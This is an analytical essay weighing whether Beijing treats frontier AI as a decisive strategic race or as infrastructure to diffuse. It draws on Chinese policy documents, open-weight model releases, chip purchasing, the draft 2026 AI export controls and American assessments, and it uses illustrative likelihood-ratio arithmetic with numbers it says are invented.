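# What China's conduct toward frontier AI shows about Beijing's beliefs

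## How a state's actions can reveal what it believes about AI

China and the United States build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models. The Chinese government has promoted the technology as a national priority since 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a long-term AI plan. Officials now encourage companies to publish their models for anyone to download, press almost every industry to adopt AI, limit purchases of chips from the American company Nvidia, and increasingly control the movement of researchers, companies and know-how across the border. Letting foreigners download a model suggests that the government is not very concerned about who has it, which seems inconsistent with keeping the people who built it in China.

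There are three main ways to read China's mixed conduct. On the decisive view, Beijing believes that whoever leads in the most advanced AI gains a lasting strategic advantage. On the infrastructure view, it believes that AI's value lies in wide use and that being first matters less. On the hedging view, it has not settled the question and is trying to do reasonably well either way. American policy depends partly on which view is right. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, noted that the wish to stay ahead of China reportedly helped motivate Washington's controls on chip exports, and argued that China did not appear to be in such a race.

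Outsiders cannot find out what Chinese leaders believe about AI just by asking them. The leaders discuss strategy in private, and their public documents have to serve several audiences at once, from county officials to foreign diplomats. Their conduct is somewhat better evidence, because acting on a belief usually costs money or rules out other options. But observers have to interpret conduct too, and they misread it in predictable ways.

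### The basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The frontier moves quickly, so a model that is there in January can fall behind by summer.

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs are good. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it, given enough computing power. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese developers (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), points out that many people reserve the term "open source" for projects that also share training data and code, which few companies do. Customers can use a closed model only through the developer's app or programming interface, and the developer can cut them off. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded or stop them from running the model.

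Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The usual Chinese phrase for it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which handles many kinds of task but may not match a person at them. A Chinese plan that uses the phrase may therefore be much less ambitious than its English translation suggests.

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is used across the whole economy and brings benefits as it spreads. Diffusion is the process by which firms, households and government offices adopt a technology for everyday use. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a small example from March 2025, when at least 72 local government agencies had built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems.

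### Important or decisive

Much of the argument about China conflates two claims. Hardly anyone disputes the first, that Beijing considers AI strategically important. The second is that Beijing considers AI decisive, which requires believing that it matters who gets there first and that a latecomer cannot make up the loss by copying the winner. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke include this idea in their account of AGI, as something that would create crucial strategic advantages for whoever reached it first.

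States guard many technologies that they do not expect to decide the balance of power. In July 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) added methods of making battery cathode materials to the export catalogue, the official list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Presumably nobody in the ministry thinks that cathodes will decide the balance of power. China leads in batteries, and officials want to keep that lead because it earns money. An export rule on AI could have the same commercial motive.

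Evidence that a government believes AI will be decisive would have to show it giving up other things it wants, such as export sales or quick adoption at home, to get advanced AI a little sooner or keep it from a rival a little longer. The familiar example is the American atomic bomb project of the Second World War, which the government hid from the public and funded before anyone knew a bomb would work.

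### Who acts when "Beijing" acts

"Beijing" here means the central leadership of the Communist Party and the state, not the city government, which has its own AI policies. Offices within a government may hold different beliefs, so it helps to know which one took each action. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, has the clearest map of these offices, though he warns that parts of it are informed speculation.

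Real power lies with the Party, where Xi Jinping and the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee set the direction, often through Party commissions that sit above the ministries. The Asia Society names the Central Science and Technology Commission, chaired by Standing Committee member Ding Xuexiang, as the top body for science and technology policy. These upper bodies approve and steer policy but seldom write detailed rules.

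The State Council issues the big development plans, including the 2017 plan and the 2025 AI+ initiative, which aims to put AI into nearly every sector. Below it, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, leads the rollout of AI+ and is involved in computing infrastructure. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator, writes and enforces most of the binding rules. It requires developers to register models and test them before deployment. For most of the past five years it tested mainly for politically unwelcome content, although Sheehan finds that it has since widened its attention to AI-enabled cyberattacks and even loss of human control. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) handles export controls.

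Chinese agencies have different jobs, so a single agency's action may reveal little about what the leadership believes. The Cyberspace Administration of China would delay a chatbot over its answers on Party history whatever the leadership thought about AGI, because censorship is its job. The National Development and Reform Commission promotes AI adoption because it is assigned to do so. A State Council plan reveals more about the leadership's beliefs, as does any decision that makes one of these agencies defer to another.

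Local governments' actions make it harder to infer what the central government believes. Between 2017 and early 2020, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they launched their own AI drives alongside the central one. From 2020, according to the Jamestown Foundation (2025), the city of Beijing and several provinces wrote AGI into local initiatives. These efforts show local officials competing for talent and investment in language they expected their superiors to like, and are weaker evidence of what those superiors believed.

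### The developers

The table describes four companies that come up often. It is based on Meinhardt and colleagues' December 2025 description, with details of Z.ai's founding and stock-market listing from *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body.

| Developer | Model family | Origin and backers |
|---|---|---|
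| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Startup that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which funded it |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Publicly traded technology group and China's leading cloud provider |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Private startup; backers include Alibaba and Tencent |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | GLM | Founded in 2019 by Tsinghua University researchers; backers include Alibaba, Tencent and state entities; listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 |

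None of the four is a government laboratory, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery firm Meituan. But private Chinese companies are not independent of the state, which invests in some developers, buys from others and can hold up any product at the registration stage. The Asia Society describes a fund controlled by the CAC that owns small "golden shares" in firms such as ByteDance, which sold them under government pressure. Companies also remember the crackdown on technology platforms that began in late 2020.

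In late 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a possible gap of up to nine months. Earlier in the year, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was roughly level with an American model from the previous December. At the start of December, Moonshot's newest model scored 46 to 47 on one widely used capability index, 11 to 12 points below the leading closed models, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

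### Weighing an action

An action is evidence for a belief only to the extent that the belief makes the action more likely. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability that Beijing would take an action if it held the decisive view, divided by the probability that it would take the same action if it held the infrastructure view. A ratio above 1 favours the decisive view, and a ratio below 1 favours the infrastructure view. If the ratio is 1, even a dramatic action doesn't help tell the two views apart.

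The ratio then updates whatever odds one started with:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds of 3 to 1 for a view correspond to a probability of 75%, and even odds to 50%.

Beijing has let companies publish the weights of near-frontier models. Whether this shows that it doesn't believe AI is decisive, as people often first assume, depends on the situation China is assumed to be in. Some invented numbers illustrate how much. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that Beijing sees AI as decisive or as infrastructure, and assumes that China leads in AI and has all the chips it wants. A leader that thought AI was decisive would be giving its advantage to rivals, so the observer gives such a government only a 5% chance of allowing releases. A leader that saw AI as infrastructure would have much less reason to object, so the observer puts its chance at 80%.

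Now suppose the observer pictures a follower that is short of chips. Publishing a model gives the leader little, because the leader already has a better one. Foreign users run an open model on their own hardware, so the follower needs fewer scarce chips to reach them. Meinhardt and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large-scale computing infrastructure of their own. Outside programmers also improve the model for free, and the leader cannot charge customers who take it. Publishing still has drawbacks, because other followers can learn from the release and the leader can learn a little. The observer might put the chance of publishing at 60% for a follower with the decisive belief and 90% for one with the infrastructure belief.

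| Imagined position | Chance of allowing releases, decisive view | Chance of allowing releases, infrastructure view | Likelihood ratio | Odds on the decisive view, before → after | Probability of the decisive view, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with ample chips | 5% | 80% | 1/16 | 1:1 → 1:16 | 50% → 6% |
| Follower short of chips | 60% | 90% | 2/3 | 1:1 → 2:3 | 50% → 40% |

The policy is identical in both rows, but it nearly rules out the decisive view for an observer who imagines a leader and only slightly weakens it for one who imagines a follower. This difference persists with other starting odds. An observer who began at 3 to 1 in favour of the decisive view would end at 16% in the leader's case and 67% in the follower's.

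Nobody has measured these probabilities, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own. The exercise is useful because it makes people ask how likely the same act would be if the other view were true, a question they tend to skip.

China's position is closer to the second row. Using data up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability score, found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, with Chinese models behind by seven months on average and never by less than four. That position can shift, though. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models from any country had lagged by an average of four months since January. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten two leading American models in a test of front-end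 coding. A week later, a British and American study of hacking ability found that the same model scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top US models, as Shen reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

The inference depends on where Chinese leaders think they stand, which may differ from either result. If they came to think they were level or ahead and kept allowing releases, the same policy would start to count heavily against the decisive view. The same act can therefore carry quite different weight as evidence in 2024 and in late 2026.

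Ratios from separate actions can be multiplied only if the actions are independent given the belief. Five independent actions with a ratio of 2/3 each would lower a 50% probability to about 12%. If all five happened because China lacked chips, they amount to little more than one observation, and the probability should stay nearer 40%.

### Four traps

The chip shortage also creates the first difficulty, which is that a constraint can look like a preference. Many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the model works on each piece of text. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time. Meinhardt and colleagues connect these designs to the compute limits that American export controls impose. A developer under those limits would economise whatever China's leaders believed, so the designs don't show that China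 prefers cheap, widely usable AI to sheer scale. Meituan's LongCat 2.0, which Gul reports was trained without any Nvidia hardware, is similarly ambiguous, because the company may have wanted Chinese chips or may have been unable to get others. Behaviour is more informative when the constraint loosens and China has a real choice, which is why Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips have attracted so much attention.

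Another mistake is to treat a company's choice as state policy. The House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) concluded that China is using open-weight models in a "deliberate" effort, supported by government policy and money, to make other countries depend on its technology. A year earlier, Meinhardt and colleagues gave a more mixed account. Official support for open source goes back at least to the 2017 plan, but it mostly consisted of creating a favorable environment. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state help, and Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a symposium only after the company's V3 model had attracted wide attention. Baidu, whose chief executive had long praised closed models, began publishing weights in June 2025 under pressure from competitors' success.

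Both accounts could be true of different years, since a government can adopt as strategy something its companies began for their own reasons. The committee was also arguing for American countermeasures, which is a reason to treat the word "deliberate" with some care. One can safely say that Beijing permits and encourages such releases. But the company usually decides whether to release a particular model, and its decision is better evidence about its business than about Xi Jinping's view of AGI.

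Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a government may hide the most telling evidence. In a mundane example from Sheehan, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries after ChatGPT appeared, but never announced it. Outsiders inferred this partly from the order of signatures on regulations. If Beijing didn't disclose which body coordinates AI policy, it would surely not disclose a crash programme to build AGI.

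So the absence of a visible programme is evidence against the decisive view, but that evidence is weaker if the state is good at hiding such programmes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government with the decisive belief would start a programme 70% of the time, and that a government without it never would. If outsiders would detect the programme 90% of the time, seeing nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.37 and lowers the probability that the government holds the belief from 50% to 27%. If they would detect it only 40% of the time, the ratio is 0.72 and the probability falls only to 42%.

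The last mistake to avoid is treating anonymous reports as announced policy. Many claims about Chinese AI policy come from unnamed people who say officials have told a company to do something. Meinhardt and colleagues were careful to write of "reports" that some DeepSeek executives faced travel restrictions. In December 2026 EconoTimes reported on a document "attributed to DeepSeek" that sets three tiers for releasing models. Even if genuine, it would be a company's paper, though readers could easily mistake it for a government rule. Anonymous reports are often right, and in China informal instructions can bind a company as firmly as a published regulation. But a report may also describe one ministry's proposal, or a temporary order that officials later dropped.

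Such reports deserve some weight, but less than an official announcement. If Beijing would impose a particular restriction with 80% probability on the decisive view and 20% on the infrastructure view, an announcement of it would have a likelihood ratio of 4 and would raise the probability of the decisive view from 50% to 80%. If there is only a press report, of a kind that appears half the time when the restriction is real and one time in ten when it is not, the ratio falls to about 2.3 and the probability rises only to 70%. If the government later publishes the rule, the ratio of 4 replaces the 2.3. Multiplying the two ratios would count the same act twice.

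## The view that Beijing treats AI as infrastructure to be spread

The infrastructure view draws on a theory about how countries gain from new technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University's Elliott School argues that scholars have paid too much attention to which country makes a breakthrough first. He puts more weight on how quickly a general-purpose technology spreads through the rest of the economy.

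Ding's cases come from past industrial revolutions. Britain pulled ahead in the first because it had many mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery for many trades. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and standardised parts across its factories. Japan dominated several electronics industries in the 1980s, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs, but Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because computers spread more widely through its businesses. In each case the winner was good at training large numbers of ordinary engineers.

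The theory makes being second look tolerable because wider adoption can make up for a slightly worse model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best AI model makes any firm that adopts it 10% more productive, and a model nine months older makes it 8% more productive. A country where firms producing 30% of output use the best model gains 3%, while one where firms producing 60% of output use the older model gains 4.8%. But this works only while the follower's model stays nearly as good. If the leader's model came to add 30% and the follower's only 10%, the leader would gain 9% and the follower, with twice the adoption, would gain 6%. Much of the disagreement over China is about whether Beijing expects the gap to widen like that.

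Ding claims less for the theory than some people who cite it. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that in the book he was not trying to explain everything about Britain's rise, only how technology gave Britain its lead in productivity, assuming technology was the main cause. In an interview with The Wire China, he also discussed his view that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. So one can accept the theory and still expect Beijing's approach to disappoint. Showing that Chinese leaders believe the theory takes separate evidence.

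### The case that Chinese leaders think this way

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing towards AGI. As part of their evidence, they reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and regarded the methods of the time as a promising step that probably wouldn't be enough. The top leaders had not made AGI a national priority. The Party's 2024 resolution on reform dealt with economic development and China's dependence on foreign technology, and the government had promoted adoption harder as Chinese models improved. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of major investment in a Manhattan Project for AGI.

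The evidence about the advisers is useful because it concerns beliefs directly, but advisers can change their minds quickly as the technology improves. AI has advanced a great deal since 2025, and an adviser who doubted then that current methods would suffice may no longer doubt it.

*National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a summer 2026 essay in American Affairs, suggests that the Chinese state may have made "a sincere and potentially well-founded judgment" about where AI's benefits will accrue, rather than settled for second place. To explain the reasoning behind such a judgment, the essay cites Kai-Fu Lee, the Taiwanese scientist and entrepreneur, who wrote in 2018 that after a breakthrough the initiative passes from elite researchers to "an army of tinkerers" who find uses for it. The essay also notes that the AI+ initiative mentions neither the United States nor competition,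 although it appeared only weeks after an American plan that mentioned both repeatedly.

However, the essay warns against assuming that the government shares Lee's opinion, says there are new reasons to think that officials take superintelligence seriously, and describes the central government as not yet committed to any one approach. These concessions bring it close to the hedging view and leave it with a narrower claim, that Chinese officials mean it when they praise applications.

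Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow who writes the newsletter High Capacity, makes the fullest version of the argument in *Does China care about AGI?* (February 2026). He asks why national policy hardly mentions AGI when the founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot say openly that they are pursuing it and Alibaba's chief executive has described a path beyond it to superintelligence. One of his explanations is that people in China are less sure than those in Silicon Valley that current methods lead to AGI, and they give longer timelines. Another is that policymakers treat AI like electricity or the internet, and he writes that "nobody 'won' the internet." He also says that AI+ closely resembles the "Internet+" policy of 2015.

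Chan also argues that Chinese discussion of AGI lacks the American idea that the winner takes all. This point matters most for telling the views apart, because a government could be certain that AGI was coming soon and still not race for it if it expected to copy the winner within a year. Chan quotes Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who told a Beijing conference that Chinese teams can rapidly replicate a technical path once someone has validated it, as they did with electric cars. But Yao works for a company, and Chan offers much less evidence that Xi Jinping or the Politburo expects to catch up so easily.

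Chan summed up his position in June 2026 on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (Hass, 2026). He said China is "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it takes AI very seriously but doesn't expect a sudden break in history.

Part of this case depends on translation. The Politburo used the Chinese phrase for AGI in 2023, and Chan says that a later article in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, showed that the phrase meant general-purpose AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) likewise treats the Chinese term as a separate concept, centred on goals such as manufacturing productivity. Yet the passage that Chan translates is more ambiguous than he allows. It equates general AI with "strong AI" and describes a system that draws inferences as a person would and solves new problems creatively, a description that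 an American lab could also give of its goal.

A month after his essay appeared, China's new five-year plan called for exploring "pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in the translation that ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes. The plan's next sentence returns to industry-specific models and practical uses, so the line is hardly a declaration of a race to AGI, but it does make it harder to base an argument on official silence about AGI.

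### What the view predicts

The AI+ initiative sets numerical targets for pushing AI into factories, hospitals and offices, as a government that held the infrastructure view would do. A government that held the decisive view could do the same, because adoption raises productivity and brings in revenue and data, all of which would help in a race. The initiative is therefore good evidence that Beijing values diffusion, but only weak evidence that it cares little about being first.

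Chan names three kinds of conduct that would discriminate better. A Beijing sprinting towards AGI, he argues, would have:

- allowed in as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could get;
- taken over data centres from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent to pool their computing power;
- moved its developers towards closed models to protect their advantage.

In February 2026 Chan saw none of these signs. Officials were balancing chip imports against the interests of Chinese chipmakers, the planned national computing network was a slow effort to connect scattered facilities, and the leading labs were still publishing their strongest models. He added that a sudden change on these points would be worth noting. His version of the view is easier to test than the others because he said in advance what would count against it.

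### The controls of 2026

His test on closed models came under strain within months. On 7 July Reuters reported that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models. On 16 October the government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through programming interfaces. If officials applied such a rule to published weights, foreigners could still use China's best models, but only as closed ones.

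Anyone who holds the infrastructure view has to explain this, along with the year's tighter limits on researchers' travel. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke had thought official support for open source was unlikely to wane soon, because China gained goodwill and outside developers' work from it. For a while, events supported their judgment. Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July that "we must" encourage open source. In August, Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* that people had been predicting a forced closure since January 2025, but the open releases had continued.

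On 30 July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Chan returned to the subject in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026). He accepted that the gap with the United States was much smaller than people had thought, but still held that the contest was about who uses the models and how. He did not discuss the export controls that Reuters had reported three weeks earlier. Other people have given more direct answers.

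One is that the draft creates a power that Beijing does not yet mean to use. Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was not shutting off the outflow but making clear that it could. This reading keeps the draft from contradicting the view outright, but it also weakens the view. A government sure that AI was ordinary infrastructure would have less need for such a power than one that thought a future model might be too valuable to share, and a government with that worry seems undecided about whether AI is infrastructure to be spread.

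Another answer is that officials are worried about hacking. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank critical of Beijing, linked the July discussions to concern about the cyber capabilities of Chinese models. It noted that the United States had briefly put controls on Anthropic's newest products in June for the same reason. Such controls, like the rule on battery cathodes, would not require a belief that AI is decisive. This seems the better answer, but it doesn't explain everything in the draft. According to AsiaOne, the 23 technologies include agents and computing clusters, and a list aimed only at hacking would probably be shorter.

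### Would a country that was behind say anything else?

Critics make the more basic objection that a country behind at the frontier would praise diffusion whatever it believed. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that the four largest American technology companies put at least $350 billion into AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts together put in less than $40 billion. On its account, open releases help to make up for the hardware China lacks. Selina Xu, who works on China and AI policy for the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, said at a Washington conference in April that it was unclear whether China was avoiding the American approach by choice or because it lacked the computing power (Kuo 2026, *The China Debate We're Not Having*).

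Chan (2026) accepted part of this in testimony to Congress that month. The testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, attributed the Chinese focus on efficiency and adoption both to Beijing's priorities and to shortages of computing power and capital.

The objection is strong against evidence that consists only of what Chinese officials say. A country that is behind in AI and believes AI will be decisive would still have reason to praise diffusion, because it would want to encourage its own companies and reassure foreign customers. Suppose, using invented figures, that it would do so 80% of the time, and that a country that is behind but sees AI as infrastructure would do so 95% of the time. The praise would then lower the probability of the decisive view only from 50% to 46%. Defenders of the infrastructure view therefore need evidence that China's being behind cannot explain.

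Beijing's enthusiasm for spreading AI predates the American chip controls and ChatGPT, so Beijing did not invent it afterwards as an excuse. The American Affairs essay traces the interest in applications to the Internet+ plan of 2015, which emphasised putting AI into cars, factories and homes. The chip controls and ChatGPT both arrived in late 2022, and Meinhardt and colleagues call them "dual shocks" to Chinese developers. But the American Affairs essay quotes the 2017 plan's aim of building a "first-mover advantage" in AI, which suggests that Beijing also cared about coming first. And in 2015 nobody had a large language model to race with, so any government interested in AI would have talked mostly about applications.

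Beijing's conduct on chips is better evidence. If Beijing praised diffusion only because it lacked computing power, it should have seized the chance to buy more, yet according to Chan it hesitated to buy the H200. However, Chan's testimony also describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make China self-sufficient in semiconductors. A government that expected a decisive contest in the 2030s might accept slower models now to avoid depending on an American supplier later. The hesitation is strong evidence against the idea that Beijing expects the race to be over in two or three years, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it expects a decisive race eventually.

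If the objection is right and openness is a laggard's strategy, Beijing should favour it less as Chinese models approach the frontier. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* said that lab leaders at the Shanghai conference in July reported no government pressure to close their models, but it suspected that the consensus was less durable than the labs believed. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* suggested that Xi's speech might prove a high point for open rhetoric, since the government could change course when a more frightening model appeared. On 1 October, two weeks before the draft controls, Fedasiuk (2026) judged in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

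That sequence is evidence against the infrastructure view, but it isn't conclusive, because models closer to the frontier are also better at hacking, so officials may be restricting them for that reason. How officials apply the controls should help separate the two explanations. If they hold back models that do well in cyberattack tests but allow the release of equally advanced ones that don't, worry about hacking would explain most of what they have done. If they hold back the strongest models, including those that aren't especially good at hacking, it would seem much more likely that China praised openness because it was behind.

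## The view that Beijing believes advanced AI will be decisive

The controls of 2026 are easier to explain if Chinese leaders have long believed that advanced AI could decide the balance of power, and if they tolerated openness only while China was behind. People who think Beijing holds this belief rely mostly on Chinese documents that mention AGI and on American assessments of what China wants.

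### The case from Chinese documents

The best-documented version of this view is Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, which the Jamestown Foundation published in October 2025. Johnson traces a line of policy back to 2017, when the State Council's plan listed theories and mathematical models of general AI among its research targets. Johnson argues that many commentators overlooked this history when they took the AI+ initiative, then a few weeks old, to mean that Beijing cared mainly about applications.

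At a Politburo study session on AI in October 2018, Xi called the technology a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global scientific competition and urged scientists to explore its uncharted areas. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two central ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded by Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. The institute's task was to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a human being. The institute is better evidence than the provincial AGI competitions that Johnson also lists, because central ministries were involved and because a goal of human-like cognition is hard to read as merely "general-purpose AI".

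Xi returned to the subject in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model. In Johnson's translation, he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Johnson added the word "decisive", so the line is weaker support for the decisive view than it looks in English. The Chinese phrase (占领先机、赢得优势) is closer to "seize the initiative and win an advantage", and elsewhere in the same article Johnson translates it as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". Xi was saying that moving early brings an advantage, which goes further than the infrastructure view would suggest, but he was not saying that an early lead would last.

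Johnson describes frontier breakthroughs and wide deployment as two inseparable pillars, and does not claim that Beijing puts AGI ahead of everything else. In this account, deployment brings the Party revenue and legitimacy, while breakthroughs give it general AI that no foreign government can cut off. Johnson therefore holds a qualified version of the view, and much of the argument is compatible with what Chan says about Beijing's interest in adoption.

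The two disagree mainly about how to read the same documents. Johnson writes that AI+ "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark", based on its passages about AI agents and intelligent devices. In June 2025, the industry ministry told its officials to plan for general large models alongside industry-specific ones, and Johnson took this as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy. But a ministry that only wanted good chatbots and better factory software could have given the same instruction.

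### What American bodies say about China

The pure form of this view also claims that whoever leads will stay ahead. Its firmest official statement is the *2024 Report to Congress* by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. All 12 members approved the report, and its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Congress would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear contracts, and the defence secretary would give the project the highest priority rating for supplies.

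The commissioners wrote that a country with a lead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor", especially where the first mover has an advantage, and that China under Xi had recognised the potential benefits of taking the lead in innovation. Together, these statements come close to attributing to Xi the view that advanced AI will be decisive, but they refer to emerging technologies in general, including quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries. The report's summary of its technology chapter says that China is developing AI for economic growth and military uses, but doesn't say that it is pursuing AGI.

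The recommendation itself is also weak evidence about China, because someone could favour an American AGI programme while believing that China had none. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, came closer to making a claim about Beijing when he told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", but "everyone" does not refer specifically to China.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has since shifted its emphasis. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* opens with a proposal for a single agency to handle economic statecraft, such as export controls and sanctions. That year's report still described what "whoever leads" would gain, but in quantum technology, with AI added in brackets, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). In March 2026, a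 Commission staff paper described China's theory of AI leadership as based on wide adoption and constant iteration rather than a single breakthrough model. The paper did not establish whether Beijing preferred that approach or had adapted to a shortage of chips.

The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's bid to control every layer of AI from chips to model weights. The AI proposals that Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarised were about security reviews for Chinese open-weight models and limits on chip exports. The commissioners may still have held their earlier view of AGI, because American companies were by then spending so much that a government programme may have seemed less necessary. But anyone who cites the 2024 report as the Commission's current judgment of China should also cite the staff paper.

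The Commission also has poor access to the people whose beliefs are in question. In July 2026, Kuiken led its first delegation to China in seven years and complained that many of the meetings it wanted did not take place, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 观察者网 (Guancha). Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology, said that Beijing saw the Commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder.

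The 2026 account closest to the pure form of this view comes from the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) describes China as a fast follower that hopes to overtake the United States by 2030 and is taking steps toward nationalising AI. Investigators for the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party took a similar view in November. They wrote that both governments "treat leadership in AI as a national security priority" and that Beijing wants the whole AI supply chain, "not just competitive applications", according to ANI's *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling* (2026).

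The House Select Committee on the CCP said China wants to control the supply chain to strengthen its military, depend less on foreign suppliers and withstand outside pressure. A government would want those things from its chip industry, or its oil industry, whatever it thought about AGI. The committee has also written that American and allied chokepoints will determine whether the Party can achieve "durable leadership" in AI. The word "durable" would support the view that Beijing believes AI will be decisive if it reflected Beijing's thinking, but here it expresses the committee's own idea of what is at stake.

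American papers often discuss how advanced AI could change the balance of power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) predicts that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance among nations, and *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, sets out how AGI might increase or reduce American or Chinese power. An American argument that AGI would be decisive is not evidence that Xi believes it, though readers who find the argument convincing may assume that Chinese leaders do too. Chinese leaders can read the same papers and may agree with them.

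### How the argument fits together

The best case for the decisive view combines these materials, starting from the claim that Chinese leaders think general intelligence is attainable. Zhu's institute, Xi's remarks after DeepSeek's success, and the line about AGI in the 2026 five-year plan all support this claim. However, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) reported that most delegates to the 2025 Two Sessions, the annual meetings of China's legislature and its main advisory body, saw AGI as distant and detached from China's economic reality. Some delegates had supported an AGI moonshot the year before. Delegates tend to follow the leadership's line, so the change suggests that in early 2025 the leadership was steering attention towards applications.

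The case then relies on the Party's power over companies. Johnson describes a "new national system" in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) also says that the Party removes the boundaries between the state, the military and private business. If so, Beijing would have little need for its own AGI laboratory. It could let China's seven or more capable developers compete, mostly at their own expense, and take charge of the winner later. That would explain why outsiders see no Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project.

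But the Party can use the same power to push AI into hospitals and factories, so that power is little evidence of which goal matters more. Johnson cites Shanda, an investment firm that recruited a Tsinghua professor to build an AGI venture, as an example of private capital moving to match Party priorities. American investors also fund AGI ventures without pressure from a ruling party, so Shanda's investment may not reflect Party direction.

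Finally, people who hold this view can explain why Beijing says so little about AGI. China still can't make enough frontier chips, or good enough ones, and its companies rent computing power abroad. On this view, announcing a race would give Washington a reason to cut off more supplies, so a serious competitor in China's position would talk blandly about productivity instead. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, is a precedent. It alarmed American officials, and in 2018 Chinese officials largely stopped mentioning it but went on pursuing many of its aims.

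Even if all of this is right, Beijing might still expect to copy the winner quickly, as Chan suggests. Xi's remark about seizing the initiative is the closest thing to Chinese evidence that Beijing expects a lead to last, but it is weak evidence, and the rest comes from Americans.

### What a government with this belief would do

If this view is right, Beijing would be expected to take the steps that Chan looked for and did not find in February 2026, such as keeping models closed and pooling computing power. It would also put state money into a few very large training runs, even if hospitals and manufacturers had to wait, and keep its best researchers at home, even if this made Chinese companies less attractive to work for. Its restrictions would tighten as the gap with the United States closed, and would cover any model strong enough to help build the next one, whether or not it was good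 at hacking.

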